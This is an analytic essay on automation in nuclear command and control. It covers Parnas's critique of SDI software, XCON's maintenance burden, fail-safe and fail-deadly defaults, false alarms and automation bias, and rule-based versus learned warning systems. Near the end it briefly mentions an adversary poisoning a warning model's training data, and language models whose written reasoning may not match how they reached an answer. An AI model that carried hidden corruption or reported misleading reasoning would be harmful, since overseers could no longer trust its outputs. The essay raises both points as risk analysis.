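People write both the program and its specification in terms of a model, a simplified picture of the world that leaves some things out. Smith gives the example of traffic lights that detect vehicles by the metal in them. The model works for cars but often fails for bicycles because they contain too little metal. A proof compares the program with the specification, so it cannot show that the model behind both leaves out bicycles. For the same reason, Smith argued, a proof for the 1960 warning system would probably not have uncovered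 the problem with the moon.

Simulation has the same limitation. An engineer who leaves the moon out of the model when writing the rules will probably leave it out of the simulated attacks too.

In 1985 computer scientists could verify programs of only a few hundred lines. They have since verified much larger ones, but Smith's argument would apply even to a perfect proof of a program of any size. The argument doesn't show that rules are worse than people, since human reasoning, as Smith says, also relies on partial models. It also doesn't indicate how often a model will fail, and an engineer may be able to make failures rare enough for the purpose.

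### The dispute over missile-defence software

The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles, made it a practical question how rare failures had to be. Its software would have to detect an attack, track the missiles, distinguish warheads from decoys and assign weapons to them within minutes. One official study estimated that this would take at least 10 million lines of code.

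David Parnas, a software engineer who had spent more than eight years on programs for military aircraft, joined the initiative's advisory panel on computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, he was the first scientist hired by the programme's office who was known to have quit. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, gave these reasons, among others, for thinking that nobody could ever trust the software:

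- Programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet warheads and decoys, and the Soviet Union could change some of these on the day of battle.
- Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a war.
- Large programs become reliable because people repair them in use. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter for this purpose, but a nuclear attack would be over before anyone could repair anything.
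- In a traditional machine, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. In software, a tiny change can produce a completely different result, so engineers cannot safely assume that a program will work between the points they have tested.

Parnas was especially critical of expert systems. He wrote that the rules programmers obtain by studying specialists are inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and that programmers then add a new rule whenever they find a case the old ones do not handle. The resulting program is usually poorly understood and hard to predict. Missile defence might not even have specialists to study, since he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

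Adding rules can make a program harder to predict. Suppose one engineer writes a rule to ignore slow objects, because they are usually aircraft. Years later, another engineer adds a rule to report any object rising from an area where enemy submarines patrol. When a slow object rises from that area, the result depends on which rule the computer applies first, and perhaps neither engineer considered the order. If Parnas was right, people who add rules to make a system more complete may lose the predictability they chose rules for.

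The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, was more hopeful in *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The group accepted much of what Parnas had said. It thought the software was bound to contain errors and expected no breakthrough that would let anyone write 10 million lines without them. It did not expect expert systems or program verification to be enough on their own. But it believed engineers could build a trustworthy system if they kept the software simple and planned it before choosing the weapons and sensors.

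The group proposed dividing the defence into small battle groups of satellites that could fight independently. Battle groups that chose targets without coordinating would sometimes shoot at the same missile, and preliminary simulations suggested that they would need about 20 per cent more shots. But an error in one battle group would not spread to the others, and engineers could infer how the whole system would perform by testing a single battle group. The group compared this with how planners judge offensive missiles. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can estimate that about 80 per cent of all such missiles would, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's.

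This answers Parnas's worry about size better than the worry about Soviet decoys. If every battle group used the same rule to recognise a warhead, one new kind of decoy could fool them all at once, and testing the groups separately against old decoys would not reveal the weakness. The panel wanted different suppliers to write different programs partly for this reason, but it also called for research into whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes. All the teams would probably have relied on the same intelligence about Soviet warheads.

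McCarthy also disagreed with Parnas, despite having described the qualification problem. In *Computing for SDI*, an unpublished draft from July 1985, he wrote that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. His example was AT&T's electronic telephone switching software, which was about as long as the proposed defence program and worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. The comparison is imperfect because callers are not usually trying to defeat the exchange, and telephone engineers can learn from faults that spoil a few calls.

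The two sides were partly judging the software by different standards. Parnas took Reagan's aim of making nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete" as the requirement, and concluded that the software would have to be extremely trustworthy. The Eastport group expected early versions only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, not to be nearly perfect. McCarthy likewise wrote that a defence could deter without being perfect. In *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz, two of the group's members, later stressed that the group's report dealt with technical and management questions and not with national policy, but how many errors a country can tolerate is partly a policy question.

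The United States never built the full system, so neither prediction was tested. Parnas's standard seems more suitable for rules that might lead to a nuclear launch. A defence that misses one warhead in ten may still be useful, but one mistaken launch would be unacceptable even if the launch system worked properly the rest of the time.

### What happened when XCON grew

Commercial expert systems provide some evidence of what happens when people keep adding rules. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers made to order from many parts, and used an expert system called XCON to work out which parts each order needed and how they fitted together. According to Wright (1993), DEC put XCON into service in 1981.

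*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that DEC's XCON program grew to 6,200 rules in seven years, and that programmers changed about half of them every year. The program still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule-based language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it. According to Wright, the most serious drawback of the rule-based approach is the effort of keeping the rules up to date, consistent and valid.

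Adding rules is difficult partly because each new rule could in principle conflict with any of the others. A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million pairs. In most pairs the two rules don't affect each other, but a programmer has to know in which pairs they do.

XCON, the standard example of success, did not impress Parnas. DEC had designed the computer parts itself and understood them well, so he thought good conventional programming could do the job better. If he was right, some of the trouble came from how programmers had organised the rules rather than from the number of exceptions in the world.

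XCON is therefore better evidence about maintaining a set of rules than about whether anyone can complete one. DEC estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of the program's product knowledge changed each year, so a complete set would soon have been out of date. Missile forces also change, though probably more slowly than DEC's catalogue did. DEC handled real orders all the time, so it could soon learn that a rule was wrong from a mistake such as a missing cable. Warning officers had plenty of false alarms to learn from, but they never had a real attack from which to learn what their rules would miss.

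### Expert systems for nuclear replanning

A nuclear war plan is also a set of instructions that people write in advance, and an attack could quickly make it out of date. Real plans involved thousands of weapons, but suppose a plan assigns just three missiles to three targets, and an enemy strike destroys the missile meant for the most important one. Someone then has to decide whether to reassign one of the two surviving missiles to that target, check that the missile can reach it, and accept that the missile's original target will be left out.

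In the 1980s the Pentagon tried using AI to help with this work in the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment. Edward Geist, who wrote *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* with Andrew Lohn for RAND, says the project was meant to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, also paid for a related program for non-nuclear warfare, which *TATR* (Callero, Waterman and Kipps, 1984) describes as a prototype expert system for choosing targets for tactical air attacks.

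These projects do not show that commanders trusted expert systems with nuclear plans. In June 1985, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I* described much of the Air Force's work on AI and related command technology as still in test beds and laboratory demonstrations. Planners also needed improvements beyond software, and *Strategic target planning*, a study of the gap between targeting theory and practice, recommended better command links and more detailed intelligence on targets.

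Written rules suit replanning better than early warning in one respect. A planner knows the range of each missile and the position of each fixed target, so a program can check whether an assignment is possible. But the program also needs current data on which missiles have survived and where the enemy's mobile launchers have gone. If the reconnaissance is two hours old, the program may follow every rule and still assign a warhead to a site the launcher has left.

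### Narrower tasks and better checks

Engineers can make a list of cases nearly complete by narrowing the task. Smith thought models had the best chance in what the computer scientist Terry Winograd called "systematic domains", where people can clearly define the relevant objects and relationships beforehand. Smith's examples include warehouse stock and the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise write that rule-based systems perform reliably under well-defined conditions.

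Transmitting launch orders can be a narrow task, since the receiver can reject any message not in an agreed format. Early warning is harder to narrow, because engineers cannot choose what appears in front of a sensor.

Even a narrow program needs someone to judge whether a case falls within its domain. Smith's examples of systematic domains also include bacterial infections of the blood, which were MYCIN's speciality. Cholera, an infection of the intestines, was similar enough for MYCIN to give advice, but the differences made that advice deadly. MYCIN's designers could have narrowed its task further by making it refuse anything other than blood infections, but they would have had to anticipate that such cases would cause trouble.

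Another remedy is to give the rules better evidence. NORAD already wanted a second kind of sensor to confirm a satellite warning. The Eastport group suggested that a system should also record how far its sensors disagreed. A report of 600 launches might come with a margin of 400 either way if the sensors gave very different counts, or 4 if they nearly agreed. If a rule activated the missile defences at 500 launches, a bare count of 600 would satisfy it in both cases. If the rule instead required the lowest likely count to exceed 500, the first report would fail, at 200, and the second would pass, at 596.

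This helps when one sensor goes wrong, but a small margin shows only that the sensors agree. The simulated attack from an exercise that reached NORAD's screens in 1979 was internally consistent. Even when sensors correctly agree that a launch happened, officers still have to work out what it means. More radars tracking the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 would not have shown whether it carried scientific instruments or a warhead.

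### Fail-safe and fail-deadly defaults

Designers can also accept that the rules will be incomplete and decide in advance what the system will do when none of them applies. When a part fails or an expected signal does not arrive, a fail-safe system goes into a state its designers consider harmless. A fail-safe railway signal, for example, turns red when it loses power. For nuclear forces, that state is usually no launch. In the late 1950s, US bomber crews sent towards the Soviet Union on warning were to turn back at a set point unless they received an order to continue, so a crew whose radio had failed would have turned back.

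In a fail-deadly system, silence or a breakdown leads to an attack. The table applies the two terms to arrangements described earlier. Perimeter appears twice because accounts of it differ.

| Arrangement | What happens if no further signal comes | Default | Error the designers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazbek, the Soviet leaders' terminals | The missile forces receive no permission to launch | Fail-safe | No retaliation if the leaders die before sending their codes |
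| Minuteman, after a single launch vote | The missiles launch when the timer runs out | Fail-deadly | An unauthorised launch if the other crews cannot block it |
| Perimeter, if the bunker crew had to act | Nothing launches | Fail-safe at the last step | No retaliation if the crew is dead or refuses |
| Perimeter, as Topychkanov describes it | Retaliation begins, if sensors have reported an attack | Fail-deadly | A mistaken launch if the sensors are wrong and every command centre is silent |

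In most accounts Perimeter combined both kinds of default, since silence from the General Staff helped to pass authority to the bunker.

The better default depends on how likely an attack is and how bad each error would be. The earlier calculation about Perimeter treated a mistaken launch and a failure to retaliate as equally bad. Suppose instead that they do different amounts of harm, F and M, and let p be the probability that a case the rules do not cover is a real attack. Launching by default then has an expected harm of (1 − p)F, against pM for doing nothing, so it is the less harmful default only if

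p > F / (F + M)

If a mistaken launch would be four times as harmful as a failure to retaliate, launching in a case that fits no rule would be the better choice only if the case were more than 80 per cent likely to be an attack. Designers write their rules with attacks in mind, so most cases that fit no rule will probably be something else, which favours doing nothing.

The main argument for a fail-deadly default is deterrence. Once warheads have landed, retaliation may save few lives or none, so M could be small. But an enemy who expects silence to trigger retaliation has less reason to attack the leaders or their communications. However, silence after an accident could also trigger a launch.

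A fail-safe default has the opposite weakness. An enemy who learned that unfamiliar events produced no response could try to design an attack that fitted none of the rules. Hruby and Miller nevertheless recommend more research on fail-safe procedures for AI in nuclear systems. They consider using AI for automated retaliatory launch highly risky and say governments should avoid it.

Both kinds of default help only when the system can tell that no rule applies or that something is missing. MYCIN could tell this with an unknown bacterium but not with cholera. If a warning system mistakes sunlight for missiles, it applies its missile rule and never reaches the default.

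Designers can instead have the system refer an unmatched case to a person. This avoids fixing the response in advance, but the person needs a working link to the system and enough time to use it. According to Smith, when officers recognised that the moon was causing the alarm in 1960, an attempt to override it failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. Smith also thought people should worry as much about a person deciding in a few seconds whether to "annihilate Europe" as about a machine making the decision. He suggested that arms negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

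## Human judgement as the check on the rules

Defenders of the Cold War systems often argue that the rules did not have to cover everything, because people assessed warnings before any launch. Officers dismissed the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and no missiles were launched. This defence works only if the person at a given post has information the machine lacks, has time to use it, and is both free and willing to depart from procedure. If any of these conditions is missing, the operator will usually just pass on the machine's answer.

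### Which posts left room for judgement

Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) sets out minute by minute how the United States would respond to a Russian missile attack. By minute 4, about three minutes after the first satellite detection, the warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real, before the radars can confirm it. If confidence is medium or high, staff contact the president, who gets a briefing of about a minute and then has up to seven minutes to deliberate. The launch order goes out by minute 20, and the first missiles leave their silos at about minute 22.

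According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, this procedure allows enough time in theory, but missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in fifteen minutes. Even if the president gave up all seven minutes of deliberation, the first US missiles would be leaving their silos just as those warheads landed.

The posts along the chain differ in the other conditions as well as in time. The times in the table come from Blair's timeline, which describes 2019, not the Cold War.

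| Post | What the person may know that the machine does not | Time to use it | Freedom to depart from procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning officers | What staff at the sensor sites report; the political situation | About three minutes for a first report | Wide, since their job is to judge |
| President | Advisers' opinions; the political situation | Up to seven minutes | Complete |
| ICBM launch crew | Very little beyond the order itself | About two minutes | None in the procedure |
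| Perimeter bunker crew | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Disputed |

Officers who assessed warnings caught all the best-known false alarms, and doubting a warning is part of their job. A launch crew's procedure is to check whether an order is authentic, not whether the person who gave it was right. A crew can stop a forged order, but a genuine order based on a false warning would pass all its checks. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly sent a practice launch order as a real one. A crew might catch such a mistake by checking the codes, but would have little other evidence of it.

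### Crews as parts of the machine

Blair, whom the National Security Archive (2019) describes as the most persistent and well-informed critic of launch on warning after the Cold War, went further. In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), which Borrie cites in Boulanin's SIPRI volume, he argued that airmen who sit in a bunker and follow preset instructions to launch under certain conditions are really part of an automated system.

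If a launch crew always does what its checklist requires, nobody outside the bunker could tell whether the crew had been replaced by a device that launches whenever it receives an order with valid codes. Commanders try to make crews this dependable because they want to be sure that crews will carry out a real order.

Blair later applied the argument to the whole chain of command, including the president. In a passage quoted in Lewis's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007), he described much of the decision process as "quasi-automatic" and called it "going to war by checklist". Lewis, an arms control researcher, was not sure "hair trigger" was a helpful phrase, but agreed there was reason to worry about how the command system would perform under great stress.

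David Hoffman made the same point about Perimeter's duty officers, whom he described as "just another cog in an automatic, regimented system". In a passage Borrie quotes, he reasoned that the officers had drilled repeatedly with the checklist, so they would naturally do as they had been trained if the highest authorities had given permission and all three conditions on the list were met.

Blair and Hoffman make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the procedure leaves the crew no room for judgement, which is well supported for American launch crews but uncertain for Perimeter's because the accounts of their instructions conflict. The second is a prediction that crews would follow the procedure even if they had doubts. No crew has ever received a real order to start a nuclear war. Drills provide some evidence, but a crew in a simulator knows that turning the keys will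 not kill anyone.

Giving crews more discretion would also have a drawback. Horowitz and colleagues describe an "always-never dilemma", in which a nuclear force must always be ready to launch on a genuine order and never launch by accident or without authority. Scott Sagan thought it effectively impossible to meet both demands. A crew that felt free to question its orders might refuse a correct order as well as a mistaken one, and an enemy who expected refusals would have less reason to fear retaliation.

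A proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin would have left the president with similarly little to decide. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) describes it as a plan for the United States to fire about fifty Minuteman missiles if satellites detected a massive attack. The government would have settled the response in advance, so the national leadership would only have had to confirm that such an attack was under way, relying on satellite data alone.

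Garwin included a later chance to stop, since the missiles could fly unarmed until they received a coded command to arm. Borning, a computer scientist, objected that the Soviet Union would see fifty missiles approaching and might retaliate without knowing that they were unarmed.

### The Johnson lawsuits

In the 1980s Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and asked American courts to rule that launch on warning handed machines the decision to go to war. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility supported him.

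The transcript of the appeal hearing, held by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1985), records the argument. Johnson's complaint defined a launch-on-warning capability as any set of procedures under which the United States might fire nuclear missiles in response to an electronic warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued that this was unconstitutional in peacetime for two reasons:

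- Only Congress can declare war, and a launch on warning would start a nuclear war before Congress could act.
- The constitution gives the president the power to wage war, and launch on warning delegated that power to a computer and removed the president's discretion.

Brisson accepted that Congress could resolve the problem concerning its own powers by approving the policy, but argued that the delegation to a computer would be unlawful whoever approved it.

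The government's lawyer, John Penrose, argued that the case raised a political question, meaning one that the constitution leaves to Congress and the president. He did not defend launch on warning as wise, and said the issue was not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans.

One judge put Johnson's theory more clearly than either lawyer had, saying that if a computer would decide whether to strike, with no human involved, then setting up the system was itself a decision to fight a nuclear war if certain events occurred. Penrose answered that Congress had approved any such system by paying for it. The judge rejected this because courts do not treat funding alone as approval.

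A district judge dismissed Johnson's case in 1984, ruling that it raised political issues that courts are not competent to decide. The appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985). It found no evidence that the government had officially adopted a launch-on-warning policy, and federal courts cannot give advisory opinions. Neither court decided whether launch on warning would hand the decision to a computer.

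Evidence was lacking partly because of how Johnson brought the case. He wanted a declaration based on public statements and did not plan to call military witnesses about their orders. Official statements were also ambiguous. Borning quotes General Ellis of Strategic Air Command as saying that launch on warning was an option "we have and must maintain", which does not commit the United States to using it. Blair told Congress that, whatever the declared doctrine, the forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning".

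A later suit by Johnson was still pending in early 1987. According to Borning's summary, it claimed that the defence secretary was already operating a launch-on-warning capability, and that the short time available would unlawfully transfer the president's powers to subordinates. This argument was easier to defend than the claim about computers, because no American computer could have launched the missiles by itself. Officers had to assess a warning, and crews had to turn their keys. But if the president had no time to think, other people might have settled the decision in advance through their procedures.

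### Experiments on automation bias

An operator with the time and authority to overrule a machine may still not do so. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own judgement even when there is evidence that the machine is wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave an early demonstration in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students performed a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. When it failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the same events among students without it. Horowitz and colleagues note that people with such aids also tended to follow the computer when their training suggested that it was wrong.

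Officers in a warning centre who relied on the computer to notice everything might miss an attack that it failed to report. Accepting the computer's wrong advice is the more important error for accidental war, because officers might then treat a false alarm as real. The figures of 59 and 97 per cent measure only the first kind of error.

Warning officers may also behave differently from the students. The students had learned that their computer was nearly always right, whereas NORAD's staff had constant practice at dismissing harmless reports, and Petrov had reasons to doubt his new satellite system. Familiarity with errors may have protected these officers from automation bias. If so, a more reliable warning system could be harder to overrule when it does go wrong. Borrie similarly worries that people used to dependable smartphones and virtual assistants may lack Petrov's scepticism.

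A much larger study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), tested how willing 9,000 adults in nine countries were to follow advice from a human or an AI system when identifying aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, and levelled off among those who knew most. This is consistent with the case of Petrov, who knew his system unusually well, though one officer is weak evidence. The task was military, but the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, and people may trust modern AI differently from a radar alarm.

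Other research has found too little trust in machines. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people preferred human forecasters to an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing each make mistakes. Schneider and Macdonald surveyed the military controllers who direct air strikes in support of ground troops and found that they tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones. Other service members dispute that finding. Such distrust would help a warning officer reject a false alarm, but could also lead the officer to reject a warning of a real attack.

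The evidence closest to the situation in a warning centre comes from combat. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, operators of the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. They had final authority to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars. Army investigators found that automation bias was widespread among Patriot units, which had a culture of "trusting the system without question".

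The Patriot cases show that trained military operators can defer to a machine when lives depend on the decision, but not how often nuclear officers would. A Patriot crew has to decide quickly whether to fire at something that may be about to hit it, whereas officers at several headquarters review a nuclear warning. The Army has since trained its operators on similar scenarios, so it evidently thinks training can reduce the problem.

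The authority to take over from a machine is also of little use to people who misunderstand what it is doing. Horowitz and colleagues give the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing everyone on board. The pilots could fly the aircraft manually, but they did not understand how its automated systems would respond.

### What the caught alarms can prove

Experiments can only approximate a warning centre, so people often rely on the historical record, above all on Petrov's case. But CNAS's *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017) points out that events could have gone very differently if the officer on duty that night had trusted the system. Petrov's decision shows that a person can catch a false alarm, but not what proportion of officers would have done so.

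A handful of successes is too few to show that human judgement is a reliable check. People caught all five of the best-known false warnings: Thule in 1960, NORAD in November 1979 and twice in June 1980, and the Soviet satellites in 1983. If the chance of catching each one had been only 80 per cent, the chance of catching all five would have been 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The record is therefore compatible with a human check that fails one time in five, which would be far too often for nuclear weapons.

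The historical record also has a selection problem. If officers had failed to catch one of these alarms and a full nuclear war had followed, there might be no historians to record it. Anyone able to study the record would therefore expect to find mostly successes, whether the human check was reliable or people were lucky.

The record also covers only false alarms, because no real attack ever took place. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right every time and would have prevented accidental war, but would have been useless for detecting an attack. Good judgement requires telling false alarms from real attacks, and the Cold War tested only how officers handled false alarms.

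The historical record could include failures that stopped short of nuclear war, and it does. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. Borning notes that they did so more than two hours after it first entered Soviet airspace, and takes this as a sign of problems in the Soviet command system. The Soviet forces made this mistake even though they had more time than any missile-warning officer would have.

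Borning wrote in 1987 that he had been unable to establish whether the Soviet warning system had suffered failures like the American ones, although Petrov's false alarm had happened more than three years earlier. Other false alarms may still be unknown because of secrecy. If people recognised many of these as false, that would suggest they were more reliable than the famous cases can show. An alarm they nearly acted on would suggest the opposite.

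### Review by several people

Defenders of the human check can reply that it never depended on one officer. In the United States, people at several command posts compared what they saw and could draw on different sources of data. Borning, though worried about computers in nuclear command, agreed with most reviewers that the 1979 and 1980 alarms had brought the country nowhere near launching its missiles. He gave most of the credit to human judgement and to procedures that gave people enough time to notice computer errors.

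A larger sample also supports this reply. None of the 147 conferences on possible threats in 1979 and the first half of 1980 led to a Missile Attack Conference. If reviewers wrongly escalated even 2 per cent of such cases on average, they would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes in all 147. But many of these cases were probably easy, so the record is weak evidence of how reviewers would handle a convincing false attack.

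The 1980 alarm also gives some support to Blair's view of crews. Borrie argues that duty officers carried out the full procedure when it arguably should have been clear that something was wrong with the system. Even after officers had correctly rejected the warning, others kept following the steps it had set off, as with the Pacific command aircraft.

Review by several people works best when they do not all make the same mistake. If three officers each accept one false warning in ten, and their errors are unrelated, all three will accept only one in a thousand. If a war scare makes each accept half of all false warnings, all three will accept one in eight. Borning expected officers to be less ready to blame a computer at times of great tension, and noted that nobody had tested the two countries' command systems with both on high alert.

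In a crisis, unrelated reports can look like a pattern. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, US military headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

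The Cuban missile crisis tested the American system more severely. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018) lists several incidents from Sagan's research. On 25 October 1962, a bear climbing a fence set off an intruder alarm, which led to a false alarm at another base, where nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off. Three days later, a radar station in New Jersey was running a software test that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a Soviet satellite happened to appear on the screen. The station reported an attack, and the warning reached Strategic Air Command.

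Neither incident led to a nuclear launch, even during the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, which supports the case for layered review. But the New Jersey warning had passed beyond the people closest to the radar. Part of the reassurance came from the lack of a detected explosion, and a country that launches on warning cannot wait for that evidence.

There are also fewer human checks once a warning reaches the president. According to Blair, senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency conference in time, in both exercises and real events. Those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. Although several officers may have to agree that a warning is real, the president can order a launch without any of them agreeing to it.

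## Explicit rules compared with machine learning for nuclear command

Writers on nuclear policy sometimes use the Cold War record to argue that governments should rely on explicit rules for nuclear command and be wary of machine learning, which builds a program by fitting it to data. The argument has three premises:

1. Rule-based systems are predictable and transparent.
2. Learned models are neither.
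3. Nuclear command needs predictability and transparency more than it needs anything learned models do better.

Mishra and Reiner, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology in 2025, come closest to making the whole argument. They think expert systems particularly suit nuclear command because these systems are deterministic and predictability and reliability matter so much there. Boulanin and colleagues drew a similar contrast between written rules and machine learning for SIPRI in 2020. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Texas National Security Review), Lin (2025) argues more fully that nuclear command needs predictability and reliability, but does not conclude that governments should use only written rules.

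The false alarms support only a limited version of the first premise. Engineers eventually traced the false numbers of June 1980 to a chip, but nobody had predicted them, and the officers watching the screens could not tell where they came from.

### Whether learned models are unpredictable

A trained model is also a fixed calculation. Once training stops, the numbers inside it, called parameters, stay the same. The model turns an input x into an output y:

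y = f(x; θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters. If engineers switch off any random choices and use the same equipment, the same input should give the same output. Many language models pick their words partly at random, but engineers can change that setting. A learned model can therefore be as deterministic as a set of rules, which weakens Mishra and Reiner's reason for preferring expert systems.

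Explicit rules and learned models differ in how people can predict their outputs. An engineer can show from the rule for Perimeter, without running anything, that authority passes to the bunker only if somebody has activated the system. With a large learned model, the engineer usually has to run a copy and look at the result. This works for the inputs tested, but there are far too many possible inputs to test them all.

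At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, said that statistical AI can produce substantially different outputs after fairly small changes in its inputs, according to Army Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). He contrasted this with traditional software, but Parnas had made the same complaint about traditional software in 1985. People can at least read a written rule to see where its output changes. For example, a rule that activates a defence at 500 launches changes its output between 499 and 500. A learned model's output also changes at certain boundaries, but nobody chose them, and engineers find them mainly by testing.

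A test that puts each case to a model only once can also hide inconsistency. Suppose a model has an independent 2 per cent chance of error on each attempt. It would score about 98 per cent on a single try but get the same case right ten times running only about 82 per cent of the time, since 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. Fixed rules give the same answer to the same input every time, but that answer can be wrong. The Oko computer, for example, would probably have reported a launch every time sunlight struck the clouds in the same way.

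### Whether anyone can read a learned model

Lin explains that conventional code is more transparent than machine learning because programmers write it as explicit instructions, so a person can in principle trace how the computer gets from input to output. An advanced learned model stores what it has learned in a vast set of parameters, which people generally cannot translate into comprehensible rules.

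He adds that machine learning is a form of statistics, so it can show that two things are correlated but cannot by itself explain why. Many written rules, including MYCIN's, have the same defect. But a doctor who doubted one of MYCIN's rules could ask the people who wrote it, whereas a learned parameter has no author who could explain its value.

Some language models now write out their reasoning step by step before answering. According to Mishra and Reiner's glossary, this makes the process more transparent and easier to verify. But the model also generates the written reasoning, which is not guaranteed to match the calculation that produced the answer. MYCIN, by contrast, assembled its explanations from a record of the rules it had used.

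Being able to read a system's logic may not help its users much in a crisis. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) point out in the SIPRI paper *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* that people who fully understand a system may still be unable to check its output if they have little time or the data are complex. On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command ordered its crews to start their engines about two minutes after the first false number appeared. Readable rules would have been more useful to the engineers who investigated afterwards.

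### Situations that no rule covers

Learned models might handle unforeseen events better than rules do. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe how AI could search large amounts of live data for attacks or unusual activity much faster than existing methods, which might give leaders more time to respond. Lin thinks AI could also help resolve conflicting signals more quickly.

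Machine learning's advantage should be greatest with harmless events. A year of recordings from the Thule radar would have contained many echoes from the moon, and a model trained on those recordings could have learned to treat the echoes as normal even if no engineer had thought of them. NORAD would have had plenty of examples by 1980, since its officers held 3,703 routine conferences in eighteen months about mostly harmless events.

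The Thule alarm came only a few days after the radar entered service, so a model could not have been trained on a year of its recordings. The Oko satellites had been in full service for about a year when sunlight caused a false alarm, and the angle of sunlight responsible may have occurred only near an equinox. A learned model can handle harmless events that its designers did not foresee only if such events occur in its training data, and a new sensor has produced little data.

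There are no recordings of a real nuclear attack. Su and colleagues report a common concern that the few nuclear crises in history provide too little training data, and that this pushes developers towards language models, whose soundness under pressure is doubtful. Engineers could train a model on simulated attacks, but it would learn to recognise simulations. The test data that reached NORAD's screens in November 1979 would have closely resembled its training data, so the model could have mistaken it for a real attack.

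Lin uses that accident to argue that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the attack as real, but that depends on where the system got its data. The officers recognised the mistake partly because they also received data directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. A learned model could have detected the mismatch if it had the same direct links, but not if it relied on NORAD's main computer. The accident is also a poor argument for written rules, because the computer that displayed the false attack was following them.

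The lack of real attacks also limits what engineers can prove by testing. If a system has a probability m of missing an attack, its chance of detecting n attacks in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Engineers who wanted 95 per cent confidence that m was below 1 per cent would need the system to detect about 300 attacks in a row, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. They would have to simulate those attacks, and the simulations may leave out whatever the designers overlooked. Rule-based systems have the same problem, but engineers can read a rule and argue about whether a particular kind of attack would satisfy it, which is much harder to do with a learned model's parameters.

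Designers could use the plentiful data on harmless events to train a model that only flags signals resembling sunlight or a satellite for officers and cannot raise an alarm. Its mistakes could not start an alert, but they might lead officers to dismiss a real attack. An enemy might try to cause such a mistake deliberately. Su and colleagues warn that somebody could corrupt a model's training data, perhaps through a cyber operation, and this could happen before the model entered service.

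### How the task affects the choice

Governments need a nuclear command system that rarely raises a false alarm and rarely misses an attack. The third premise is that predictability and transparency matter most, but a predictable and transparent system can still be dangerous. These qualities are valuable mainly because they help people find errors before they cause harm, and how valuable that is depends on the task.

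Lin proposes six conditions that make a use of AI in nuclear forces less risky. The table applies them to predicting when missile parts will fail, Lin's example of a lower-risk use, and to judging whether a missile warning is real.

| Condition | Predicting part failures | Judging a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Usually | No |
| Businesses use something similar | Yes, for machinery | Not closely |
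| People have time to review the output | Yes | A few minutes |
| People can check the output against the facts | Yes, by inspecting the part | Only afterwards, and never yet for a real attack |
| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | Only if officers keep other sources |
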